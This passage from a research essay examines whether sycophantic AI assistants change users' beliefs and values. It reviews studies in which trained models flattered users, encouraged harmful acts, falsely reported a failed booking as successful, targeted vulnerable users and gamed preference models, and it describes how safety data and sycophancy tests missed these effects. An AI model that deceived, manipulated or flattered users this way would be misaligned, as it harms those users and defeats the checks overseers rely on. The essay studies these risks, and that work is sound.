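Only the companies have the data to estimate how common attachment and reliance are. Attachment may be equally common among OpenAI's and Anthropic's users, even though OpenAI's figure is higher, because OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations. OpenAI found potentially heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users. In the December sample of Claude conversations, severe attachment appeared in 1 in 1,200 (0.08%) and severe reliance in 1 in 2,500 (0.04%). Suppose 0.15% of Claude's users were attached to it, used it five times as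 often as other people, and showed their attachment in a tenth of their conversations. Signs of attachment would then appear in about 0.075% of conversations, close to Anthropic's figure.

Neither company's figure shows that its assistant caused the attachment or reliance. In about a quarter of the Claude conversations with moderate or severe reliance, users appeared to have lost or rejected their other sources of support. Some may have turned to Claude because they were already isolated. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is better evidence that flattery itself makes people more inclined to confide in an AI, because it assigned assistants at random.

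## Whether training on approval teaches models to influence users

When a flattering assistant makes people more inclined to confide in it, the change may be an accident, or training may have favoured the model because it has this effect. The weak claim that training on approval favours responses people already like is easily confused with the strong claim that it teaches models to change people so that they approve more. If Nina has always enjoyed hearing that she was right, a model that tells her so illustrates the weak claim. Under the strong claim, a model would learn to make her enjoy it more, because users who enjoy it give higher ratings.

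Value corruption by optimisation requires the strong claim, or something close to it, to be true. A model that only caters to Nina's tastes might change her values as a side effect, but nothing in its training would steer the change towards higher ratings. If the strong claim is true, training selects for changes that raise ratings, and more powerful training should produce more of them. A milder process might also be enough. If flattery happens to make people like flattery more, flattering models will score higher each time a company collects new ratings, even if no training run ever rewarded a model for changing anyone.

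### Catering to existing tastes

Much of the early evidence for the weak claim comes from a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, who tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four kinds of task. The assistants praised a poem, an argument or a maths solution more when the user said they liked it or had written it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them, as in the exchange about rice. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet if asked.

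The study's finding that people tend to choose agreeable answers depends on GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Together, these features predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a preference model trained on the same data.

The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. To make the sycophantic answers convincing, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. The preference model behind Claude 2 chose the sycophantic answer over a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually favoured a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained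 correction too, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were judging replies to someone else's mistake, so when they chose a false answer, it had probably convinced them rather than flattered them.

Later work supports the weak claim but limits it. Shapira and colleagues had public preference models score replies to factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, using 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

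*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on real people. The researchers trained a small Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to AI answers in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people talked to the trained models and to untrained ones without knowing which was which. On ten-point scales, the trained models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting as a companion rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher for specificity. Participants gave higher ratings for all three traits. On a 100-point scale, ratings rose by 2.25 points with each extra point of sycophancy and by 4.88 with each extra point of specificity. Multiplying these figures suggests that sycophancy added about 1.1 points to the trained models' ratings and specificity about 2.2, so people liked the trained models mainly for reasons other than flattery.

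These results are not evidence for or against the strong claim, because the participants had rated other models two years earlier and nothing the new models wrote could change those ratings. A preference model also usually stays the same while a company uses it to train an assistant. Changing a user's tastes can be rewarded only if that user's later reactions affect the model's score or which model the company chooses next.

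### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues built a system in which users' later reactions did affect the model's training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. They treated the simulated users' reactions as thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, trained the model on these votes, and repeated the cycle with the updated model.

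The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings they tried:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for things such as drug use or theft, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.
- When a booking failed, it learned to tell the user that it had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
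- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks, which made them much more likely to do it.

The encouragement and the political agreement fit the weak claim, since these users already wanted support. The false report of a booking comes closer to the strong claim, because the model earned a better vote by giving the user a false belief. The advice about smoking comes closest. In that setting, which the researchers call unrealistic, users who followed the advice enjoyed it and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model gained by changing what they did and how they felt.

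The users' values did not change in any of the four settings. Each simulated conversation lasted only one or two turns, and users had no way to come to care about different things. The study therefore shows that training can teach models to exploit people as they are, and sometimes to alter their beliefs and choices, but it could not have detected whether training also teaches models to change people's values.

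In the therapy setting, the model learned to target the users who would reward harmful encouragement, even when they made up only 2% of users, and it gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from cues in their background and earlier conversation. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about a paid annotator, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. An assistant that remembers a user's past conversations has far more cues about that user.

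The safeguards had limited success. Adding standard safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, though the model's scores on safety tests improved. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped more, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and still steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Sharma and colleagues' tests for sycophancy often did not detect the effects of the harmful training. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original's.

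How far this applies to real people depends partly on how accurate the simulation is. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, hold its own conversations and rank the four models. It picked the same favourite as the real person in 32.3% of trials. Chance would give 25%, and people's own rankings and ratings agreed 68.8% of the time. The simulated users also valued relationship-seeking less than the real ones did, so a simulation may underestimate some risks and exaggerate others.

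Williams and colleagues answer that their result holds if only a small minority of people react as the simulated users did. That is a good answer to doubts about how common exploitable users are, but it does not show whether models would change people's values, because the simulated users' values could not change. There is some evidence from real people about beliefs. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators into giving wrong feedback on factual and coding questions.

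### Why a longer horizon could help and harm

One remedy for flattery is to lengthen the training horizon, the period over which the reward is added up, so that it includes any regret the user later feels. Suppose Nina consults an assistant every week and rates it out of 5. If it flatters her about her quarrel with Ruth, she gives it 5. The quarrel then ends their relationship, and Nina blames the assistant and gives it 1 every week after that. If it is candid, she gives it 3, makes up with Ruth and gives it 4 every week from then on.

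The assistant could instead spend the first week persuading her that friends who criticise her are not worth keeping. She dislikes this and rates the assistant 1 that week. But the persuasion works, so she does not miss Ruth and rates the assistant 5 every week after that.

| What the assistant does | Total after one week | After two weeks | After five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters Nina | 5 | 6 | 9 |
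| Is candid | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| Makes her care less about critical friends | 1 | 6 | 21 |

Training favours flattery when it uses one week of Nina's ratings and candour when it uses two. With five weeks of ratings, it favours changing her values, even though that got the lowest rating in the first week. The longer horizon discourages flattery because Nina comes to regret it, but it also rewards the assistant for removing the value that would have caused her regret.

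Carroll and colleagues show that this problem is general. Under weak conditions and over a long enough horizon, a system that maximizes the sum of people's ratings as they give them always has an influence incentive, a reason to change the person who rates it.

Asking about regret directly would not necessarily solve this, because a lack of regret can mean that a person's values have changed, as with the Claude users. The same problem could affect the proposal by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, to reward assistants for outcomes that appear days or weeks later, such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals.

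An incentive has no effect unless the model learns to exploit it during training, and long horizons make this difficult. Anderson and colleagues explain that platforms rarely learn whether a conversation later changed a user's behaviour, and that when they do, they can't easily tell which reply was responsible. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became so unstable that the models were not much more harmful than those trained with horizons of one or two. They expect better methods to make any manipulation more effective.

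*UserRL* (2025) describes a way to credit each turn of a conversation with the rewards that follow it, with less weight on later rewards. Its simulated tasks include persuasion, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026). *RLVER* (2025) trained models on the emotions of simulated users, and the results depended heavily on how those users behaved. Models that did not reason before replying scored 61.7 after training with ordinary simulated users but 19.8 with more demanding ones.

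Training over whole conversations does not by itself stop models from gaming their reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the reward was the average score a preference model gave to the replies in a conversation. The trained model still used some of the same tricks as in single-reply training, such as asking several questions at once. It could gain by steering the conversation but could not change the preference model that judged it, whereas a real user's standards might change during the conversation.

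### What companies reward

Meta has used heart reactions, which arrive quickly, partly because they predict whether new users will still be active 8 to 14 days after they start. Han and colleagues chose hearts after comparing several kinds of feedback with this measure of retention. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up votes. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to send hearts and to return. The researchers warn that retention can be much harder to model, which is a practical reason to train on hearts instead.

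OpenAI has relied on users' choices more than its account of the thumbs signal in GPT-4o suggests. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported this in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. In passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, people involved in training say that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that GPT-4o learned from which ones they preferred. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little in science or reasoning. But users liked GPT-4o so much that engineers kept using the method for later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. In December 2025, Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reported that Altman wanted "better use of user signals".

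These choices between answers are immediate judgements, so they mainly create the pressure that the weak claim describes. Return visits reflect users' behaviour over a longer period. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company does not measure success by time spent, but does pay attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. The company treats a return as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, but a user who has grown dependent on reassurance will also return.

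None of these accounts describes an assistant trained directly on return visits. Recommender systems come closer. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) sets out a method for Pinterest that ideally aims to make people return and stay active. Because that is hard to optimise, the method predicts whether someone will open a recommended image and what they will do next, and uses those predictions to reward the system.

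Return visits can still shape an assistant when a company chooses which version to release. Such visits counted in favour of HH, the GPT-4o version that Hill and Valentino-DeVries described. Choosing among a few versions is a much weaker form of optimisation than training, which adjusts a model thousands of times. But the choice is based on real people's behaviour over days, so it could favour a version that changes users even if nobody trained that version to do so.

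### How to test the strong claim

The weak claim holds if it allows for large differences between raters and between questions. Training on approval reinforces some flattering answers because people or preference models already favour them, but it can also make other flattering answers rarer. The strong claim has some support for beliefs and choices, mostly from simulations, but it has not been tested for values.

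*PRISM-X* provides a little evidence against rapid change in what people want from AI. The share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025. Yet when Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 statements about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. People may be reluctant to disown their own words, though, and the statements were about AI, not about what participants owed their friends.

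A direct test would train two versions of the same model on several weeks of conversations with volunteers. The first version's reward would be the volunteers' live ratings. The second's would come from a preference model fitted to the ratings each volunteer gave before the study. Changing a volunteer's tastes could raise the first version's reward but not the second's.

The researchers would then randomly assign new volunteers to one of the two versions or to the original model. Everyone would rate the same set of answers and take the belief-correction test before and after several weeks of use. If people who used the first version came to prefer its kind of answer more than people who used the second did, and correcting their beliefs did not remove the difference, training would have taught the model to change preferences in its own favour. If both versions changed people equally, and more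 than the original model did, the change would more likely be a side effect of what both had learned to write.

Williams and colleagues did not train on real users because it would have been expensive and, in settings like theirs, ethically doubtful. Researchers could start with harmless tastes, such as a preference for long answers or a style of music. A positive result would show that training can teach models to change what people like, but not that moral values are as easy to change. A company that already compares model versions on real users could run the final stage at little extra cost by asking some of them to rate the same answers before and after.

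## Whether small effects add up

Even if training never teaches a model to change its users, flattery may change them slightly as a side effect. Most of the effects found so far are small, and a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation is hard to notice in any one person. Such effects would have to grow to corrupt values on a large scale. They could grow because each person talks to assistants for years, because hundreds of millions of people do so, or because the assistants become more capable, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

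### More time

Suppose flattery makes someone more willing to take personal problems to an AI, by 0.1 points a week on a seven-point scale. If half of the accumulated effect fades each week, the total levels off at 0.2 points. If nothing fades, it reaches 5.2 points in a year, nearly the full length of the scale.

The effect might also reinforce itself, because people who have become more inclined to consult an assistant will probably use it more. If half still fades each week but each accumulated point adds 0.3 to the next week's push, the total levels off at 0.5. If each point adds 0.5, the extra push cancels the fading and the total grows as if nothing faded.

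| | After 1 week | After 3 weeks | After 4 weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half fades each week | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Half fades, but each point adds 0.3 to the next push | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Nothing fades | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 5.20 |

Three weeks of data can help separate these cases, since an effect that never fades should triple between the first week and the third. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the shift towards seeking advice from the AI appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like levelling off. Participants' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. Only the feeling of being understood by the AI kept growing, and it grew faster with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. But a level effect could also be a single lasting change, and nobody can tell without later surveys.

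A longer trial studied a related trait. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to increase or decrease its attempts to befriend people. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the friendlier versions. The researchers describe this as wanting the AI more while liking it less.

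Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, so the increase may partly have been a reaction to saying goodbye. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, the opposite of what Ibrahim and colleagues found. The two trials used different models and kinds of conversation, and their results are not consistent about which effects build up over time.

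Talking to an AI could make people prefer it, which could lead them to use it more and change further as a result. There is some evidence for the first step. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people described an emotional experience to either an AI or another person for five minutes. Those who talked to the AI became more willing to choose one next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. These studies did not establish the second step, and they did not compare flattering support with candid support.

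Studies that last a year or more have no randomised comparison group. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people, whose average score for dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20. Their positive and negative attitudes to AI both weakened over the same period. The rise in dependence had not levelled off, but AI became more useful and more common during that year, so people might have come to depend on it without any flattery. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, a possibility that simple models of accumulation leave out.

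Some changes outlast a conversation. In an experiment on moral judgements by Teng and colleagues, a chatbot pushed some participants to judge acts more strictly. Their average rating of how immoral an act was rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and two weeks later it was 4.7. The researchers contrast this with conformity to other people, which usually wears off within about three days. But that part of the analysis included only 26 people. Each scenario also came up in only one conversation, so the result shows that the effect fades slowly, but not that repeated conversations add up. And the chatbot was persuading people rather than flattering them.

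Most of the evidence suggests that the effects of sycophancy do not grow steadily over a few weeks. There is no such evidence for years of use, since no randomised trial of this kind seems to have lasted longer than about a month.

### Loops between a user and an AI

Two mathematical models describe how small effects could grow without any new push from outside. Both concern beliefs.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who starts out undecided about whether vaccines are safe. In each round the user voices one of the two opinions, each with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic chatbot reports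 whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The user updates their belief perfectly but assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply multiplies the odds in favour of one opinion by 1.5, so an undecided user becomes more than 99% certain of an opinion after twelve more replies for it than against it. Once a user leans one way, they voice that opinion more often, and the chatbot supplies more evidence for it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99% sure of the false opinion. With a chatbot that always flattered, half of them did, and the other half became equally sure of the truth. Even a chatbot that flattered in a tenth of its replies significantly raised the rate of false certainty.

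Chatbots that invented evidence at random also misled users, but less often than sycophantic ones, so the feedback loop causes some of the harm. Forbidding the chatbot to state anything false reduced the spirals but did not end them, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic also did much better. They were safest with the most sycophantic chatbots, which they soon learned to ignore, but remained vulnerable to those that flattered them up to about half the time.

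These results rule out the idea that only foolish people can be misled. They don't show how often people are misled, because the simulated user can't consult friends, doctors or newspapers and never ends the conversation. The model also assumes that the question has a factually correct answer. Applying it to moral questions requires assuming that people treat a chatbot's agreement as evidence about what is right.

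In the second model, from *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), many people share one AI, and each estimates the same unknown quantity from their own noisy observations. The AI learns from their beliefs and gives them a combined estimate. They treat this estimate as independent information, although it already includes their own beliefs, so each belief is counted again every time the cycle repeats.

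Whether this matters depends on the product of three numbers: the number of users, how much the AI trusts each user, and how much each user trusts the AI. A trust level of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. If the product is 1 or less, repeated observation eventually leads everyone to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the feedback between the users and the AI outgrows the new evidence, and the group is certain to settle on a false estimate (lock-in). With 100 users, lock-in occurs if both trust levels exceed 0.1. With a single user and a personal assistant that trusts them as much as itself, it occurs only if the user trusts the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues add that people may give each other's views less weight in larger groups, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

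They also simulated 100 people, each played by a small language model, who consulted a supposed expert that only summarised the group's opinions. Opinions varied at first but converged near one extreme on all four topics, which included population decline and a US Supreme Court ruling.

Real conversations gave a less clear result. In records from 167,062 users of a public ChatGPT site, the range of moral, political and religious ideas narrowed over a year in messages to GPT-4 but widened in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six of their measures pointed to narrowing after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. People can also write about a narrower range of moral topics without coming to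 agree about them.

### More people

In one model, separate flatterers drive people apart, while in the other, a shared AI that learns from everyone draws them together. Sycophancy is closer to the first case, which makes it harder to argue that it corrupts human values in general. An assistant that agrees with everyone confirms both a socialist's values and a libertarian's, and it need not push the two people in the same direction.

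Batista and Griffiths proved a version of this for beliefs. If people voice each opinion with a probability equal to their confidence in it, and the AI returns evidence that supports the opinion they voice, the population's average belief doesn't change, but individuals become more and more certain. If 100 people like Nina each thought there was a 60% chance that they were at fault in a quarrel, then after enough conversations about 60 would be nearly sure they were at fault and about 40 nearly sure they weren't.

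Real people would probably divide less evenly, because most would rather have been in the right. If all 100 describe the quarrel in the way that suits them, an assistant that mirrors their accounts will move nearly all of them towards believing they were innocent. So flattery can push people in a common direction on questions where they all want the same answer, above all whether they have behaved well. This fits the experiments, in which flattery made people on both sides of political issues more extreme, but made people in quarrels feel more justified on average, at least compared with criticism. If flattery does affect values, it is therefore more likely to make people generally less ready to admit fault than to make them converge on any political or moral creed.

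An assistant that mirrors its users could also keep their values as they are. Tomašev and colleagues simulated assistants that pull users back towards a record of their past values, and derived how far a user lags behind a steadily changing world. At the model's standard settings, and ignoring other people's influence, a person lags by 20 steps without an assistant and 40 with one. If the assistant updates its record five times as fast, the lag falls from 40 steps to 24.

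In this model, sycophancy hides how out of date the assistant has become. If a user who saw the mismatch clearly would rely on the assistant 37% of the time, sycophancy of 0.8, on a scale where 1 would hide the mismatch completely, raises that to 82%. The calculation treats the values that suit current conditions as the ones to aim for. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change can be a moral necessity, and then the assistant's pull would help.

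Entrenchment leaves what a person cares about unchanged, so it is not preference corruption in the strict sense, but it can still keep them from developing values they would have endorsed. If Anna would have become more forgiving after a few years of arguments with her family, an assistant that kept confirming her present standards would have prevented that change, and surveys before and after would show no difference.

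A population could drift in one direction for other reasons. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI deliberately seizing power. They treat ideas and customs as competing to spread. Until now these have needed human minds to spread, which has limited the harm they could do, because communities that followed ruinous ideas tended to lose out to others. If AIs come to write, pass on and select most of culture, an idea could spread without benefiting the people who follow it.

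AI could also speed up the search for content that exploits people's weaknesses, leaving societies less time to build up resistance the way they slowly did with spam. Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of this in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text could later bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

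Flattery has only a secondary role in this account. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to turn to AI partly because it can offer unlimited affection and patience, which other people cannot. That would help explain why people let AI into their lives, but not how their values would change afterwards.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that culture would lose an old constraint once human labour was no longer needed, but doubts that it would turn against people. It argues that people will decide what culture is in demand as long as they own most of the wealth. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who flourish. Slow harm also gives people time to understand it and respond. A defender of the original paper replied that this treats consumers' preferences as given, when culture largely forms them, so whoever produces most of the culture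 also shapes the demand for it. Another reader thought that a small share of AI-written content might be enough to keep humane ideas competitive, because people can absorb only a limited amount.

The essay also tries to make the best case for a world in which everyone loses power, though its author still thinks it more plausible that some people would keep it. Flattery is more prominent in this scenario. Companies sell assistants that flatter in increasingly subtle ways, and customers prefer those that play down bad news about where society is heading. People might then not notice that they were doing badly, which would weaken the essay's own argument that they would copy those who flourish. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reply to such criticism, objects that each answer hands the problem to another institution. People expect the state to make up for lost wages, culture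 to keep the state honest, and the economy or the state to keep culture humane, although all of them may be weakening together.

There is evidence that effects on individuals add up to some polarisation of opinion across a population, and limited evidence that they add up to a shared drift towards self-approval. The evidence is against the idea that flattery alone moves everyone towards the same values. The larger cultural argument is still a forecast, because AIs do not yet produce and select most of culture, as it assumes they will.

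### More capable systems

Better training has reduced the flattery that OpenAI and Anthropic measure in their own models, but models have become friendlier in other ways. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behavior toward users. The scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. This behavior differs from flattery, but the trend shows that training does not remove every trait that pleases people.

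It may also favour moderation. Participants in the four-week trial found moderately friendly versions the most appealing and became the most attached to them. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, constant flattery did not harm wary users, but occasional flattery could still mislead them. A chatbot restricted to true statements misled these users even more than one that invented evidence, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. A crude assistant might tell Nina that she did nothing wrong, while a subtler one could list three things that Ruth really did and leave out something that Nina did. The subtler response would pass tests for false statements or excessive praise.

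Stronger systems may have more influence because they can learn more about each user, but the evidence for this is mixed. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given basic facts about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters 64% of the time. But *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a large 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and others, in which tailoring arguments to the individual had a small effect compared with the model's size, later training and rhetorical strategy.

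In a trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people sought relationship advice from a model every day for five days. For some, the model had access to their earlier sessions. For others, it had a profile of them from a survey, and for the rest it had no information about them. How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, though personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. In the four-week trial, giving the model access to earlier conversations also made no difference to how appealing people found it.

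If persuasive power comes mainly from general ability and training, an assistant could become more influential without knowing anything special about Anna. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment by Landes and others (2026), in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. A stronger model can justify bad advice better, which is close to Wei Dai's fear of an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. It can also justify good advice better. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and others, an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% by disagreeing with them in short conversations, and the effect lasted at least two months.

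Greater persuasive power could therefore lead to either outcome, depending on what developers train the model to do with it. The persuasion studies support the claim that AI can change people's minds, and the companies' tests are evidence against the claim that stronger models must flatter more. None of these studies tested whether subtler flattery replaces the crude kind as models improve. Researchers could test this by giving several generations of models the same one-sided accounts of quarrels and counting how many relevant facts unfavorable to the user each model leaves out.

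## What an assistant should protect

Developers have to decide whether an assistant should aim for what users approve of now, what they would endorse on reflection, or their welfare as someone else judges it. These aims usually coincide. Someone who asks for help with a broken spreadsheet wants it fixed, would still want that after thinking it over, and is better off once it works. The aims conflict mainly when people ask for help while angry, frightened or lonely.

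### One message, three aims

One night Helen learns that her sister Kate has sold their late mother's piano. She pastes a furious message to Kate into an assistant, asks it to make the message hit harder, and says she wants to hear that she is right. The message ends by telling Kate never to call again. Helen mentions in passing that she stopped reading Kate's emails about the house in March, so Kate may have asked her about the piano. A month ago she told the same assistant that she hoped she and Kate would become close again.

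An assistant that tries to win Helen's approval tells her that anyone would be furious, sharpens the insults and ignores the emails. Helen gives it a thumbs-up, and that rating stays the same even if she regrets the message the next morning.

An assistant that serves Helen's reflective values has to estimate what she would want if she knew the facts and had calmed down. It has only a hope she mentioned a month ago and one remark about emails to go on. It might tell her that losing the piano this way must hurt, point out that Kate may have written to her about it, and admit that it can't yet tell who is right. It could then offer to write the message and ask whether she wants to read the emails first. Reflection doesn't always favour peace. If Helen had described years of humiliation and several failed attempts to make up, the same aim would support a clear and final message.

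How an assistant would serve Helen's welfare depends on whose theory of welfare it uses. If its designers believe that close families make people happier, it would suggest a phone call instead of sharpening the message, even if Helen would still want to be rid of Kate after careful thought. An assistant that cared only about her welfare would also have a reason to lie to her if a comforting lie would calm her down.

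### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, combines these aims by giving each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. A user-level rule applies until a user or developer explicitly changes it, while hints in the context can override a guideline.

Under OpenAI's user-level rule against sycophancy, the assistant should help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". The facts it gives should stay the same however the user phrases the question, and its feedback on people's work should be constructive. OpenAI also rules out white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI counts it as a violation to reply that she surely will if the user is truly sorry.

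A separate OpenAI guideline covers cases like Helen's. Models should assume that users want to learn, improve themselves and find the truth. If a conversation seems to conflict with a user's long-term goals, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. In OpenAI's example, a user who is quitting tomorrow asks for a resignation letter. The model has stored in memory that the user is saving for a home and wants a steady income, so it raises the conflict before drafting anything. Writing the letter without mentioning the conflict would break the guideline. Similarly, a model should remind Helen of what she had hoped for with Kate, but write the message if she still wants it.

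This is a weak form of serving reflective values, because the model's guess about deeper goals affects what it mentions but does not overrule the user. In another example, a frustrated user says they don't want to hear both sides, and the model agrees to present things from the user's perspective. OpenAI says it requires an explicit instruction to change defaults such as truthfulness so that users can see the change and the model's behaviour doesn't shift with the mood of the conversation. Helen's anger is therefore not enough to make the model less candid. Her request to hear that she is right might be enough, though she could also be asking for an honest opinion that she hopes will be favourable.

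Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can also override the sycophancy rule, subject to the company's usage policies. For its own products, including ChatGPT, OpenAI promises that personalisation will not override any rule above the level of a guideline. Choosing a friendlier personality should therefore not lead to flattery.

The main changes to the *Model Spec* since the GPT-4o update of April 2025 concern motives and reliance. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 version added a section that forbids models from pursuing goals of their own, such as raising revenue. OpenAI has since described that section as a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit, rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help them.

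In October 2025 the company added guidance on delusions and mania, and a root-level rule called "Respect real-world ties". The assistant may not form any relationship with a user that undermines their "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". For example, if a user feels like giving up on their friends, the assistant must not reply that people let you down and that the user can rely on it instead. Because the rule protects the user's desire for human interaction as well as their capacity for it, it comes close to forbidding one kind of preference corruption. The December 2025 version added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 version clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

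OpenAI's models do not always follow these rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models on 596 prompts that covered all the text-based rules. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. These are averages across all the rules, so they are weak evidence about sycophancy in particular.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement than on ranked rules. Anthropic wants Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by adding something to people's lives.

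Anthropic's test for reliance is close to the idea of reflective values, since it depends largely on whether the person would endorse relying on Claude if they thought about it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and in that case Claude can simply write it. If they have said they want to learn, Claude should help them do so. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping them find other sources of support.

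The constitution also encourages independent thinking. Claude should offer balanced perspectives where they are relevant, be wary of promoting its own views to so many people, and respect users' right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic rules out white lies and wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude could help Helen write a forceful message, but it should not sincerely assure her that she is right if it has reason to doubt that.

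Anthropic also warns Claude against being paternalistic or moralising, and leaves Claude to weigh that warning against the user's long-term interests. This discretion makes it easier for Claude to treat a passing quarrel differently from a long history of abuse. It also makes Claude's behaviour harder to predict than a ranked list of rules would, and gives users fewer explicit rules to cite when they think Claude has misjudged them.

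### A mode for well-being

Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should offer at least one widely available mode optimised for users' long-term well-being, and that users should opt in to it. By well-being they mean how far a conversation supports someone's life over time, which can include discomfort, as hard training does for an athlete. They would measure it with follow-up questions and established questionnaires on topics such as life satisfaction.

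Users of this mode would also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what the user asks, so it would sharpen Helen's message. A collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and might ask Helen what she wants Kate to understand. A coach challenges the user, and would bring up the emails. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement briefly, and Helen could overrule it or change its role.

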